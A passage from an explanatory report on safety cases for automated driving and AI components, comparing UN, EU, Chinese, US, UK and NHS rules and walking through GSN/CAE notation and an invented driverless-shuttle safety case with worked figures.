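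Regulators have good reason to leave such things open. A reaction time that suits a city shuttle may be pointless for a lorry on a motorway, and a threshold fixed in 2026 could soon be too lenient for the technology. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the drafters, after roughly ten years of work, chose the safety case over a single clear-cut performance measure. The drawback is that an authority that wants to refuse approval has to win an argument, whereas with a threshold it could point to a failed test.

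### What the guidance adds

A guidance and interpretation document will accompany both texts. It explains terms, gives examples of evidence, and covers safety case structure, simulation credibility and confirmatory testing. It also proposes thresholds for the in-service events that companies must report. But it creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so a manufacturer that follows a different method may still comply.

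The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation. The vehicle forum had a version to consider in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. Some countries wanted to finish the guidance earlier. Others objected that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records. The first manufacturers to apply may have to work from a draft.

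Drafters are already working on a second phase of the rules. One paper from Japan covers end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. These systems can respond flexibly and rely less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. But outsiders have little insight into their decisions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. Japan proposes to identify the issues, consider whether such systems need specific requirements and only then amend the text. For now, their manufacturers face the same requirements as everyone else, but their safety cases may be harder to write because a manufacturer cannot easily argue separately for recognising a pedestrian and deciding to brake when one model does both.

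Other papers concern the division of responsibility. Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier that sells the same system to five vehicle makers would then not need five full assessments. The paper also lists difficulties: the requirements are hard to split, companies might withhold information from one another, and it could become unclear who is legally responsible. A second British paper covers what the vehicle should do if it expects help from a remote control centre and does not get it. The European Commission wants companies to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. A faulty software update might cause every vehicle in a fleet to make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens with human drivers.

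### The European Union

The EU adopted its own rules for approving driverless vehicles in 2022, without waiting for the UN. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between two points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The shuttle between the station and the hospital would fit the fixed-route category.

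The EU combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer because the Commission considers the systems too complex for tests alone. In the application form, the manufacturer gives its acceptance criteria and its choice of nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The rules define an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for the people in the vehicle and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

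This definition is more specific than the UN's general concept, but it does not specify who is driving the comparison vehicle. The average driver is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk, so a system could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one. The definition also refers to overall risk, so it seems to allow a shuttle that protects its passengers very well but puts cyclists in slightly more danger than a normal bus does. To rule this out, a manufacturer would have to set separate criteria for each group.

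The EU also limits how many driverless vehicles can be registered under its small-series scheme. A vehicle type may be exempt from certain other approval rules as long as no more than 1,500 are registered in the Union each year. In March 2026 the Commission took a step toward lifting this limit for valet parking, saying that the systems are ready for large-scale production and that UN rules on steering and braking now include requirements that such cars can meet. The amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds detailed requirements for these systems.

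Some requirements are concrete. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must not hit any road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. Testers place an object behind a curve, in the middle of a parking space, and within a metre of the top or bottom of a ramp, where the car's tilt may make a sensor point over or under the object.

Even here, the result depends partly on what the manufacturer claims about its own product. The test object is the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. Suppose a system detects a standing child one metre tall but not a crawling toddler. Taken literally, the definition makes the standing child the test object, and the system passes. The duty to avoid all collisions still applies to the toddler. The approval authority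 may demand further tests and sets the criteria for passing, but it has to notice the problem first.

The EU rules cover operators in much less detail. They define a transport service operator but require the manufacturer to prove safety. For valet parking, the manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance even if another company runs the service. The amended rules require the manufacturer to make arrangements, such as contracts, with every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the system. So if the shuttle is safe only when its sensors are cleaned every morning, the manufacturer has to make sure that the bus company agrees to clean them.

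EU rules leave member states free to regulate traffic and the safety of local transport services, so member states can impose their own duties on the operator. An approved shuttle may therefore still need national permission for its route, and the conditions could differ between Lyon and Leipzig even though the same safety case supports its approval in both.

### China and the United States

China helped draft the global technical regulation and has turned the same approach into a stricter national standard. GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, is mandatory and covers cars, buses and goods vehicles with automation at Level 3 or Level 4, at which the system no longer relies on a person to take over. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

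Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes the national requirements as more detailed than the global ones. They also strengthen user training and information to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the standard sets clearer minimum levels of safety for each degree of automation and adds standardised test scenarios. If the user of a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must bring itself to a safe stop and be able to change lanes to do so. The UN's 2021 lane-keeping rules did not require the ability to change lanes.

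A manufacturer in China will therefore know more about what it has to achieve. Standard scenarios also make it easier to compare companies. But engineers may tune a system to the scenarios in the standard, and a system that passes all of them may still be unprepared for others. Scenarios and a safety case can complement each other, because the scenarios set a minimum and the safety case has to cover what they leave out.

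The United States requires less proof in advance. Manufacturers self-certify against federal safety standards, which do not explicitly address driverless vehicles, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Many of these standards cover hardware that engineers can test on a stationary vehicle or a track. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car's brakes and lights even if no federal authority has examined how well the car recognises pedestrians.

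NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is adapting the standards, but slowly. In 2026 it proposed changes to standard 102, on gear selection, and standard 135, on light-vehicle brakes, to suit automated driving. Both were still proposals on 3 July, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Such changes remove obstacles for vehicles without a gear lever or brake pedal, but they do not establish how well a vehicle has to drive.

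NHTSA is relying on voluntary guidance for that. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that runs for a year and could be extended. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, roadworks and encounters with emergency services. These topics overlap heavily with Regulation 185, but companies would not be required to follow the guidance. In January, NHTSA also asked the public whether the draft global regulation would conflict with existing federal standards. If the US government adopts the global text into national law, the safety case could become a federal requirement.

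States decide most questions about operation, including whether and where a robotaxi company may run its vehicles. A manufacturer may therefore need different evidence in different states for a vehicle it has certified only once.

According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, type approval depends mostly on the records a company produces before the sale (tests, inspections and the approval file), while self-certification depends mostly on the reports that reach the regulator afterwards. Driverless vehicles make the difference larger. An American regulator may learn from a crash about a weakness that a European one could have found in the safety case, if the manufacturer had recognised it and written it down.

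### Two duties in British law

Under the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once a vehicle has passed type approval, the transport secretary must also decide whether it satisfies the **self-driving test**. The manufacturer must have designed the vehicle to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. In deciding this, the transport secretary must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles, on which the Department for Transport consulted in June 2026.

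By law, the principles must aim for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. They must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. Meeting the first aim would not guarantee the second, because a robotaxi could drive as well as a careful human and still cause more injuries overall if people used it for journeys they would otherwise have made by train.

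The British debate shows how hard it is to agree on the comparison. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked the public about three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Department also held six workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the standard, especially once they heard that it is higher than average, but often found it ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and one participant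 suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

The Department now proposes to require only that automated vehicles match a careful and competent driver. It argues that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and could delay vehicles that might save lives. It also notes that nobody has defined a higher standard or can measure it. Nobody has put a number on "careful and competent" either, which weakens this last argument. British driving examiners and vehicle authorities have worked together on a list of behaviours for automated vehicles, which may make "careful and competent" easier to apply. But a list of behaviours does not settle how often a vehicle may fail to show them.

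The Act is clearer than the UN and EU rules about who is responsible for what. Every authorised vehicle has an **authorised self-driving entity**, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. For journeys with no one in a position to take over, the Act also provides for a **licensed operator**, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

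If the shuttle stops on a level crossing because it has mistaken a flapping plastic sheet for a person, the self-driving entity has to explain the mistake and correct the software. The operator has to notice that the shuttle is standing on the rails and get the passengers to safety. Before it receives a licence, it has to convince the authorities that it can do this. One company may take on both roles, but it then has both sets of duties. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false or misleading safety information, so managers have a personal reason to take care over the evidence. Much of the practical detail is still to come. In June 2026 the Department had yet to consult on the authorisation process.

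### Health software in England

England's health service divides the duties even more clearly. DCB0129, *Clinical Risk Management: its Application in the Manufacture of Health IT Systems*, applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management: its Application in the Deployment and Use of Health IT Systems*, applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. The current versions date from 2018, and both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England, which runs the health service, has been reviewing them.

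The two standards require the same steps. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The organisation keeps a log of hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm to patients, decides on measures to reduce the risk, and then writes a clinical safety case report. Neither standard sets a general level of acceptable risk. The manufacturer and the hospital each define their own criteria and must justify the risk that remains.

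For example, the manufacturer of software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations can show that its database is correct and that a warning appears within a second. But it cannot show that a particular hospital has transferred every patient's allergies from the old records, that doctors on a busy ward read the warnings, or that staff know what to do when the network fails. Those hazards belong in the hospital's own safety case, which builds on the manufacturer's. The hospital has to redo its safety case when it changes how it uses the software, even if the manufacturer has changed nothing.

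Driverless vehicles raise the same kind of problem. A shuttle manufacturer knows how well clean sensors perform, but it is the bus company that knows whether they are cleaned. The EU expects the manufacturer to deal with this by contract, and the UK will license the operator. In health care, the operator has to write its own safety argument. Someone with local knowledge then looks for hazards, but the work takes time and expertise, and a small clinic may have little of either. A hazard can also be left out of both the manufacturer's and the operator's documents if each assumes that the other has dealt with it.

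The health standards are also weaker because they do not require a regulator to approve either safety case before the software goes into use. The manufacturer gives its report to the hospital, and the hospital's management decides whether to go ahead. An approval authority for vehicles, by contrast, can refuse a manufacturer whose argument does not convince it. Health software that counts as a medical device must also meet device regulations.

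| Rules | Who must show it | What they must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver | Approval authority | Before approval and in service, from about the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Manufacturer | Safe performance of the whole driving task | Depends on national law | Once a country adopts it |
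| EU 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | No more overall risk than comparable manual driving | Approval authority | Before approval and in service, since 2022 |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Manufacturer | Detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 | Chinese authorities | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
| US federal standards | Manufacturer | Compliance with standards that do not explicitly cover driverless vehicles | Certifies for itself | Before sale |
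| US state rules | Mostly the operator | Whatever the state requires for operation | State authorities | Varies by state |
| UK Act, authorised entity | Usually the manufacturer or developer | The vehicle drives itself safely and legally | Transport secretary | At authorisation and while in use |
| UK Act, licensed operator | Operator | It can detect and handle problems on journeys | Licensing authority | Before and during service |
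| England, DCB0129 | Manufacturer | Acceptable clinical risk from the software | The organisation deploying it | Before release and after changes |
| England, DCB0160 | Hospital or other user organisation | Acceptable clinical risk in local use | Its own management | Before use and after changes |

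## How is a safety case built?

Rules that require a safety case mostly leave its layout to the company. Engineers usually work backwards from the conclusion they need. They ask what would have to be true for it to hold, ask the same about each answer, and stop when a test report, calculation or record can settle the point.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of such reasoning in 1958. CNRS's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* explains a well-known example in which someone claims that a man called Harry is a British subject. When a sceptic asks why, the speaker offers the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. If the sceptic then asks what birthplace has to do with nationality, the speaker needs a general rule that connects the two, such as that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. Toulmin called this rule the **warrant**. The word "usually" is needed because Harry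 may since have become an American.

Test results also need a warrant. Suppose a shuttle's camera software detects 3,995 of 4,000 pedestrians in a test. This is evidence of how well it will detect people outside the station next week only if the pedestrians in the test resemble them. Unlike an engineer who only lists test results, the author of a safety case has to write this condition down, and others can then dispute it.

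### The parts and the two notations

Safety engineers have turned Toulmin's scheme into a small set of building blocks:

- A **claim** is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle stops within 12 metres".
- The **context** fixes what the claim covers, for example the route, the weather and the software version.
- An **assumption** is a statement that the authors rely on without supporting it in the argument.
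- A **strategy** explains how several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- **Evidence** is a record that supports a claim directly, such as a test report.

The two most common notations for safety cases are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

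GSN is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York, strongly influenced by Toulmin's work, devised it in the early 1990s. Its current definition is Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims (called goals) go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, and references to evidence (called solutions) in circles. An assumption goes in an oval with an A beside it. A justification, which explains why the authors consider a claim or strategy acceptable, goes in an oval with a J beside it. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is still to be developed.

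CAE comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard and has only the three elements in its name. Its arguments correspond to GSN's strategies, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows authors to leave them out where the reasoning is obvious to the intended readers. For less obvious reasoning, CAE offers **side claims**, which state why the smaller claims are enough. If engineers argue that a shuttle is safe because its brakes, steering and software are each safe, the side claim would be that the interaction between these parts does not endanger anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a claim asserted without any support becomes an assumption.

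The choice between the two is largely a matter of taste. GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, so readers can spot them quickly. CAE diagrams are simpler, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses them for readers new to both notations. Authors can also use numbered text instead of diagrams. No notation ensures that an argument is sound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that GSN only documents what authors assert, and recommends reviewing the structure critically both during and after writing.

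### An invented example, step by step

The following safety case and all its figures are invented. It covers the driverless shuttle between the railway station and the hospital, which now runs at up to 25 km/h and has to meet a stricter limit than in the earlier examples. A camera and a neural network, together called the detector, have to find pedestrians.

The manufacturer's top claim is that the shuttle will have fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres. The context limits this claim to the four-kilometre route, in daylight, without snow, with one particular version of the software. "The shuttle is safe" would be too vague for any evidence to support or refute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes this problem for top claims in general.

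**The hazards.** The engineers list the ways the shuttle could injure someone in a collision and give each a share of the permitted total, which is one injury collision per million kilometres. They allow 0.3 for pedestrians whom the shuttle fails to recognise in time, 0.2 for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle, and 0.2 for cyclists and other vehicles combined. They allow 0.1 for needless braking that causes another vehicle to run into the back of the shuttle, and 0.1 for technical breakdowns. The remaining 0.1 is a reserve for hazards that nobody has thought of. If every hazard stays below its share, the total stays below one.

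**How far the detector must see.** The camera takes ten images per second. The software treats something as a pedestrian once the detector has found it in three out of five successive images, which takes up to half a second. The brakes need another 0.3 seconds to respond, and then slow the shuttle by 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 25 km/h, or 6.94 metres per second, the shuttle needs this distance to stop:

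*d* = 6.94 × 0.8 + 6.94² / (2 × 4) = 5.6 + 6.0 = 11.6 metres

The engineers require detection from 20 metres. That leaves 8.4 metres to spare, in which the camera takes about twelve more images.

**How often the detector may fail.** Counts on the route suggest that the shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten kilometres, or 100,000 times per million kilometres. If the detector misses someone, a laser scanner that knows nothing about pedestrians should still trigger the brakes, because it reacts to any solid object ahead. The engineers expect the scanner to fail in one of a hundred such cases. They also assume that nine out of ten people whom both systems miss will get out of the way unhurt. If *m* is the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, the expected number of injury collisions per million kilometres is:

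100,000 × *m* × 0.01 × 0.1 = 100*m*

To keep this below 0.3, *m* has to be below 0.003, so the detector must miss fewer than three pedestrians in a thousand. Without the scanner, the limit would be three in a hundred thousand. The scanner raises the limit a hundredfold, but only if it catches the people the camera misses.

The engineers also need a figure for single images, because the detector works on one image at a time. If it found a pedestrian in 95% of images and its errors were independent, it would find the person in fewer than three of five images about 1.2 times in a thousand, which is within the limit of three in a thousand. But errors in successive images tend to occur together, as with the factory robot, so the engineers keep the 95% as a target for developers and apply the limit to whole encounters, which testers can count directly.

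No detector can find a pedestrian the camera cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van, so the shuttle has to drive differently. If it slows to 14 km/h wherever an obstacle could hide someone, it needs only 5 metres to stop, by the same formula. People may still step out closer than that, and the share of 0.2 allows for this.

**The evidence.** The engineers now attach records to the lowest claims. In outline, the argument looks like this:

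- Claim 1: The shuttle has fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres.
  - Context: four-kilometre route, daylight, no snow, up to 25 km/h, software version 3.2
  - Strategy: limit each hazard to a share of the total
  - Claim 1.1: Failure to recognise pedestrians in time causes fewer than 0.3.
    - Assumption: The shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten kilometres.
    - Assumption: Nine out of ten pedestrians whom both systems miss stay unhurt.
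    - Claim 1.1.1: The detector misses fewer than three in a thousand pedestrians.
      - Evidence from data: 600,000 labelled images from one year on the route, with a log of who labelled and checked them
      - Evidence from testing: 5 misses in 4,000 encounters that the developers had never seen
    - Claim 1.1.2: The laser scanner stops the shuttle for 99 out of 100 people whom the detector misses.
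      - Evidence from fallback behaviour: 9 failures in 2,000 runs with the detector switched off
    - Claim 1.1.3: The shuttle can stop within 11.6 metres.
      - Evidence from testing: 300 braking runs on a wet track, the longest 11.2 metres
  - Claim 1.2: Pedestrians who step out from behind obstacles account for fewer than 0.2.
    - Claim 1.2.1: The shuttle slows to 14 km/h wherever an obstacle could hide someone.
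      - Evidence from simulation: 50,000 simulated passes of parked vehicles
      - Evidence from testing: track runs that match the simulated stopping distances to within 0.4 metres
    - Claim 1.2.2: At that speed, too few people step out within 5 metres to exceed the share. (not yet developed)
  - Claim 1.3: Cyclists and other vehicles account for fewer than 0.2. (not yet developed)
  - Claim 1.4: Needless braking causes fewer than 0.1. (not yet developed)
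  - Claim 1.5: Technical breakdowns cause fewer than 0.1. (not yet developed)
  - Claim 1.6: Hazards not on the list cause fewer than 0.1. (not yet developed)

A reader can check a safety case from the bottom up, asking at each step whether the lower claims are enough to establish the one above. For instance, a reader could challenge the step from the scanner tests to claim 1.1.2 because the testers used ordinary pedestrians rather than the ones the camera had missed.

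Reducing one hazard can also increase another. Developers can make the detector miss fewer people by letting it react to fainter signs of a person, but it will then brake for more shadows, which uses up the share in claim 1.4. Somebody who sees only the pedestrian tests would not notice the extra braking.

### Compliance, process and performance

The shuttle's engineers will support some of these claims by citing a standard, others by describing their working methods, and a few by measurement. These kinds of argument cannot replace one another.

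An argument from **compliance** relies on the company having followed rules. One of Adelard's examples is that the wiring conforms to the relevant electrical standards. This works well for wiring because the committee that wrote the standard could draw on engineers' long experience of how wiring fails. It would also work for much of claim 1.5, on breakdowns, where ISO 26262 applies. Compliance supports the claim that the company has dealt with known dangers in a known way. It gives little assurance about dangers the committee did not have in mind. Even where a standard fits, readers may question how the company applied it. One example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group assigns integrity levels to two protection systems, and according to the guidance, a reader could reasonably ask whether those levels suit the hazards.

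An argument from **process** describes what people did. The shuttle's manufacturer might explain that it trained its labellers, that a second person checked a sample of their work, and that a separate team collected the test data. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, uses arguments of this kind to establish confidence in what the main argument depends on, such as the data and the model. For each of these, the paper lists the qualities it should have and the activities meant to ensure them.

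In one example, systems have failed to handle pedestrians pushing bicycles, as in the Tempe crash, so the developers require enough such people in the training images. An analysis shows that they are not under-represented. This is a good reason to expect the detector to do better with them, but it does not establish how often the detector will still fail, because a careful team can produce a poor detector if the task is hard enough.

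Only an argument from **measured performance** can support a number such as three in a thousand. The five misses in 4,000 encounters support it directly, subject to the statistical uncertainty of a sample that size, but only for this version of the software and for encounters like those in the test. The measurement also depends on a process argument, because it would be worthless if the developers had trained the detector on the test images.

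Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle needs more than a lower overall risk to be acceptably safe. They say the company must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid driving that would count as negligent in a human, and conform to the industry's safety standards, among other things. The shuttle could meet its top claim and still fail on these points, for example if most of the people it injured were wheelchair users, or if it regularly drove through red lights at empty crossings. A fuller safety case would need further claims to cover such problems.

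Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classify arguments differently, as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative, and stress that real safety cases mix them. A comparative argument is tempting for the shuttle because a bus company already has accident records for the same streets. The manufacturer could claim that the shuttle drives no less safely than the bus drivers. It would not have to justify a limit of one per million kilometres, but it would have to show that the two services carry similar people at similar times.

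### What the main guidance adds

A company that wrote a safety case without outside guidance would probably leave something out. The main guidance documents cover different parts of the work. AMLAS covers a single learned component, UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and the services around it, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the use of AI in road vehicles. Burton's categories help an author identify missing evidence.

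**AMLAS** stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It comes from the University of York, and its most recent full description is by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. It divides the work into six stages:

1. decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component
2. translate these into requirements that developers can train and test for
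3. collect the data
4. train the model
5. verify the model with data that its developers have not seen
6. integrate it into the real system

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for project details. Developers fill in the blanks as they work and end up with a safety case for the component. They often have to return to an earlier stage, for instance when a test shows that they need more images of heavy rain.

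Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the stages on a car that has to recognise British stop signs. They start much as the shuttle's engineers did, from the number of signs that a careful and competent driver might miss, the braking distance and the number of images, and arrive at three requirements. Within 80 metres, the detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of images. It may report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and it has to place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. With a camera that takes ten images per second, a 1% rate would produce up to 360 false reports an hour, so later software has to filter out isolated ones.

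Developers usually train for a single score rather than three separate requirements. Mean average precision, a common score for object detectors, combines missed objects, false alarms and errors of position. In the example, the model must score at least 0.90. A model could reach 0.90 with very few false alarms but too many missed signs, so the developers have to show that reaching the required score ensures that the three original requirements are met.

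The score also has to hold in bad conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain and fog, several angles of glare, damaged signs, and signs that are up to half hidden. The data must cover every realistic combination. Paterson and colleagues say the data also has to be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled and balanced between types of object. The images in their example come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not occur on British roads. The developers also add artificial images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones.

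In verification, a separate team then collects difficult but realistic cases that might make the detector fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In the example, a tool adds artificial fog to the test images, and the score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale. The developers can argue that the detector is robust enough if they separately establish that fog never gets that thick in normal operation. The team may also use mathematical proof, but this takes so much computing that it does not yet work for many of the large networks in industrial use.

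For the shuttle, AMLAS would mostly improve the support for claim 1.1.1. Checking whether the data is complete would lead the team to consider people on crutches and in wheelchairs, who are common outside a hospital. But AMLAS assumes that engineers have given the component the right requirements, so an error in the figure of three in a thousand would pass through all six stages unnoticed. It is also designed for components that learn from labelled examples before release, not for systems such as large language models. An end-to-end system would have no separate pedestrian detector to take through the stages.

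**UL 4600**, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, has a much wider scope. The current, third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, described the standard to Underwriters Laboratories as requirements and lessons that inform what goes into a safety case. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe a road test.

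The standard's main use is as a list of things that a safety case has to address. Its long lists of prompts cover matters such as maintenance, misuse, people near the vehicle and damage to sensors. Those writing the safety case may leave out what does not apply, but they must also assess infrastructure and support services if safety depends on them. For the shuttle, this would raise questions missing from the outline above, such as who cleans the laser scanner and what happens if a passenger's coat gets caught in the door. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the lists, so treating them as a form to fill in would be a misuse of the standard.

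A company can conform to UL 4600 without showing its safety case to anyone outside. Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that an independent assessor must examine the case, but may be an employee of the same company. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that readers can trace each claim to its evidence, while experts within the development team assess the technical substance. A statement that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore means that the company has addressed the required topics, but not that an outsider found the safety case convincing.

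**ISO/PAS 8800** lies between the two in scope. ISO published the first and current edition in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a form ISO uses when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. The document covers AI components in road vehicles, from their requirements and data to their behaviour in service, and calls for a safety argument about them. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance specific to learned components, such as how to specify and check their training data. For the vehicle as a whole, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient at higher levels of automation.

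None of these documents specifies how much evidence is enough. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, approaches that question by tracing how an error in a network leads to harm. Limits in the training data or the design leave the model with a weakness, a triggering condition exposes it, and the resulting error can cause harm if nothing downstream corrects it. Burton sorts evidence into four categories by which point in this chain it concerns.

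*Category 1* is the measured failure rate of the whole learned system. In simplified form, the system passes if

1 − *λ* ≥ *AC*

where *λ* is the share of tested inputs on which the system breaks its safety requirement, and *AC* is the smallest acceptable share of successes. For the shuttle's detector, *λ* is 5/4,000, or 0.00125, so 1 − *λ* is 0.99875, and *AC* is 0.997. The detector passes. Burton warns that this sum treats all inputs as equally likely. In reality some situations are far more common than others, and nobody knows exactly how often the difficult ones occur on the road.

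In *Category 2*, engineers therefore examine the model's weaknesses one by one. They check whether the errors cluster, whether small changes in an image alter the result, and whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted. (Of all objects that it reports with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should really be there.) For the shuttle, it would matter most who the five missed pedestrians were. If they had nothing in common, the later software or the scanner would have a good chance of dealing with similar errors. If all five were in wheelchairs, the average miss rate of 0.00125 would be too low for wheelchair users and too high for other pedestrians.

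*Category 3* covers measures that act while the system is running, such as the laser scanner, a check that pedestrians do not vanish between images, or a lower speed in rain. Their value depends on the share of dangerous errors they catch, which engineers call diagnostic coverage. In claim 1.1.2 it is 99%. Missed pedestrians are generally harder to catch at this stage than false alarms, because later software has nothing to examine. So it can make sense to train a detector that misses fewer people but raises more false alarms, and to filter out the false alarms afterwards.

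*Category 4* covers changes to the design, such as better training data, a different type of model or a narrower operational design domain. Engineers make these changes when the other evidence is not convincing, and then measure again. If the detector had missed five wheelchair users, for example, they would collect more images of wheelchairs, retrain the detector and repeat the tests with new data.

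The categories make it easier to see what a safety case lacks. Many studies of machine learning improve a single property, such as robustness to noise, without showing that this reduces dangerous failures. Burton wants people writing safety cases to choose evidence that leaves as small a "leap of faith" as possible between the measurements and the claim. He expects that for many applications even a good combination of evidence will not be enough until the company restricts what the system does.

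### What Waymo shows and what it keeps private

Some companies have published how they build their safety cases. In July 2019, sixteen months after the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division released a framework that anyone could use, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The robotaxi company Waymo described its approach in March 2023 in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues.

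Waymo's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. It applies to the whole ride service, including dispatch, roadside help and the staff who advise the cars remotely. The company divides hazards into three groups:

- Architectural hazards come from the way the vehicle is built, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from the way it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
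- In-service operational hazards come from its surroundings and daily use, such as an intruder getting into the car.

Each group needs its own acceptance criteria. For driving behaviour, Favarò and colleagues check whether the criteria together cover five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the car or someone else caused the conflict, which ability is at stake (obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions), whether the car is working normally, and whether a criterion judges single events or only totals. This is more thorough than the shuttle's outline. For example, a total of injury collisions mixes cases in which the shuttle surprised a pedestrian with the reverse, and Waymo's scheme would require engineers to consider both.

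Waymo then checks the credibility of the argument from the top down and of the evidence from the bottom up, and whether staff apply the methods. It writes its claims in ordinary language in tables instead of drawing diagrams. The work continues after release. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the result as a cycle in which Waymo develops safety into the system, predicts that it is acceptable, and then gains confidence from experience.

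Favarò and colleagues state that theirs is "a methods paper, not a results paper" and that it is not the safety case itself. They present the dimensions on which Waymo sets acceptance criteria, but not the full set of criteria with their limits, the claims that rest on them or the evidence for each claim. Waymo also publishes research on its testing methods and crash record, which outsiders can use to judge how the cars have performed. However, they cannot check whether the company's argument before a release was sound, or which doubts it considered and dismissed.

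Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. The auditors found that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases, and the recommendations of AVSC, an industry consortium.

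The audit is evidence of compliance and process. It makes it more likely that Waymo's engineers apply a consistent method and do not write the case afterwards to suit a decision. In its announcement, Waymo does not say that TÜV SÜD repeated any tests or judged whether the acceptance criteria were strict enough. For the invented shuttle, such an audit would confirm that the manufacturer has a sound procedure for setting its limit of three missed pedestrians in a thousand, but the public would still not know what the limit is.

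## Where does doubt remain in a finished safety case?

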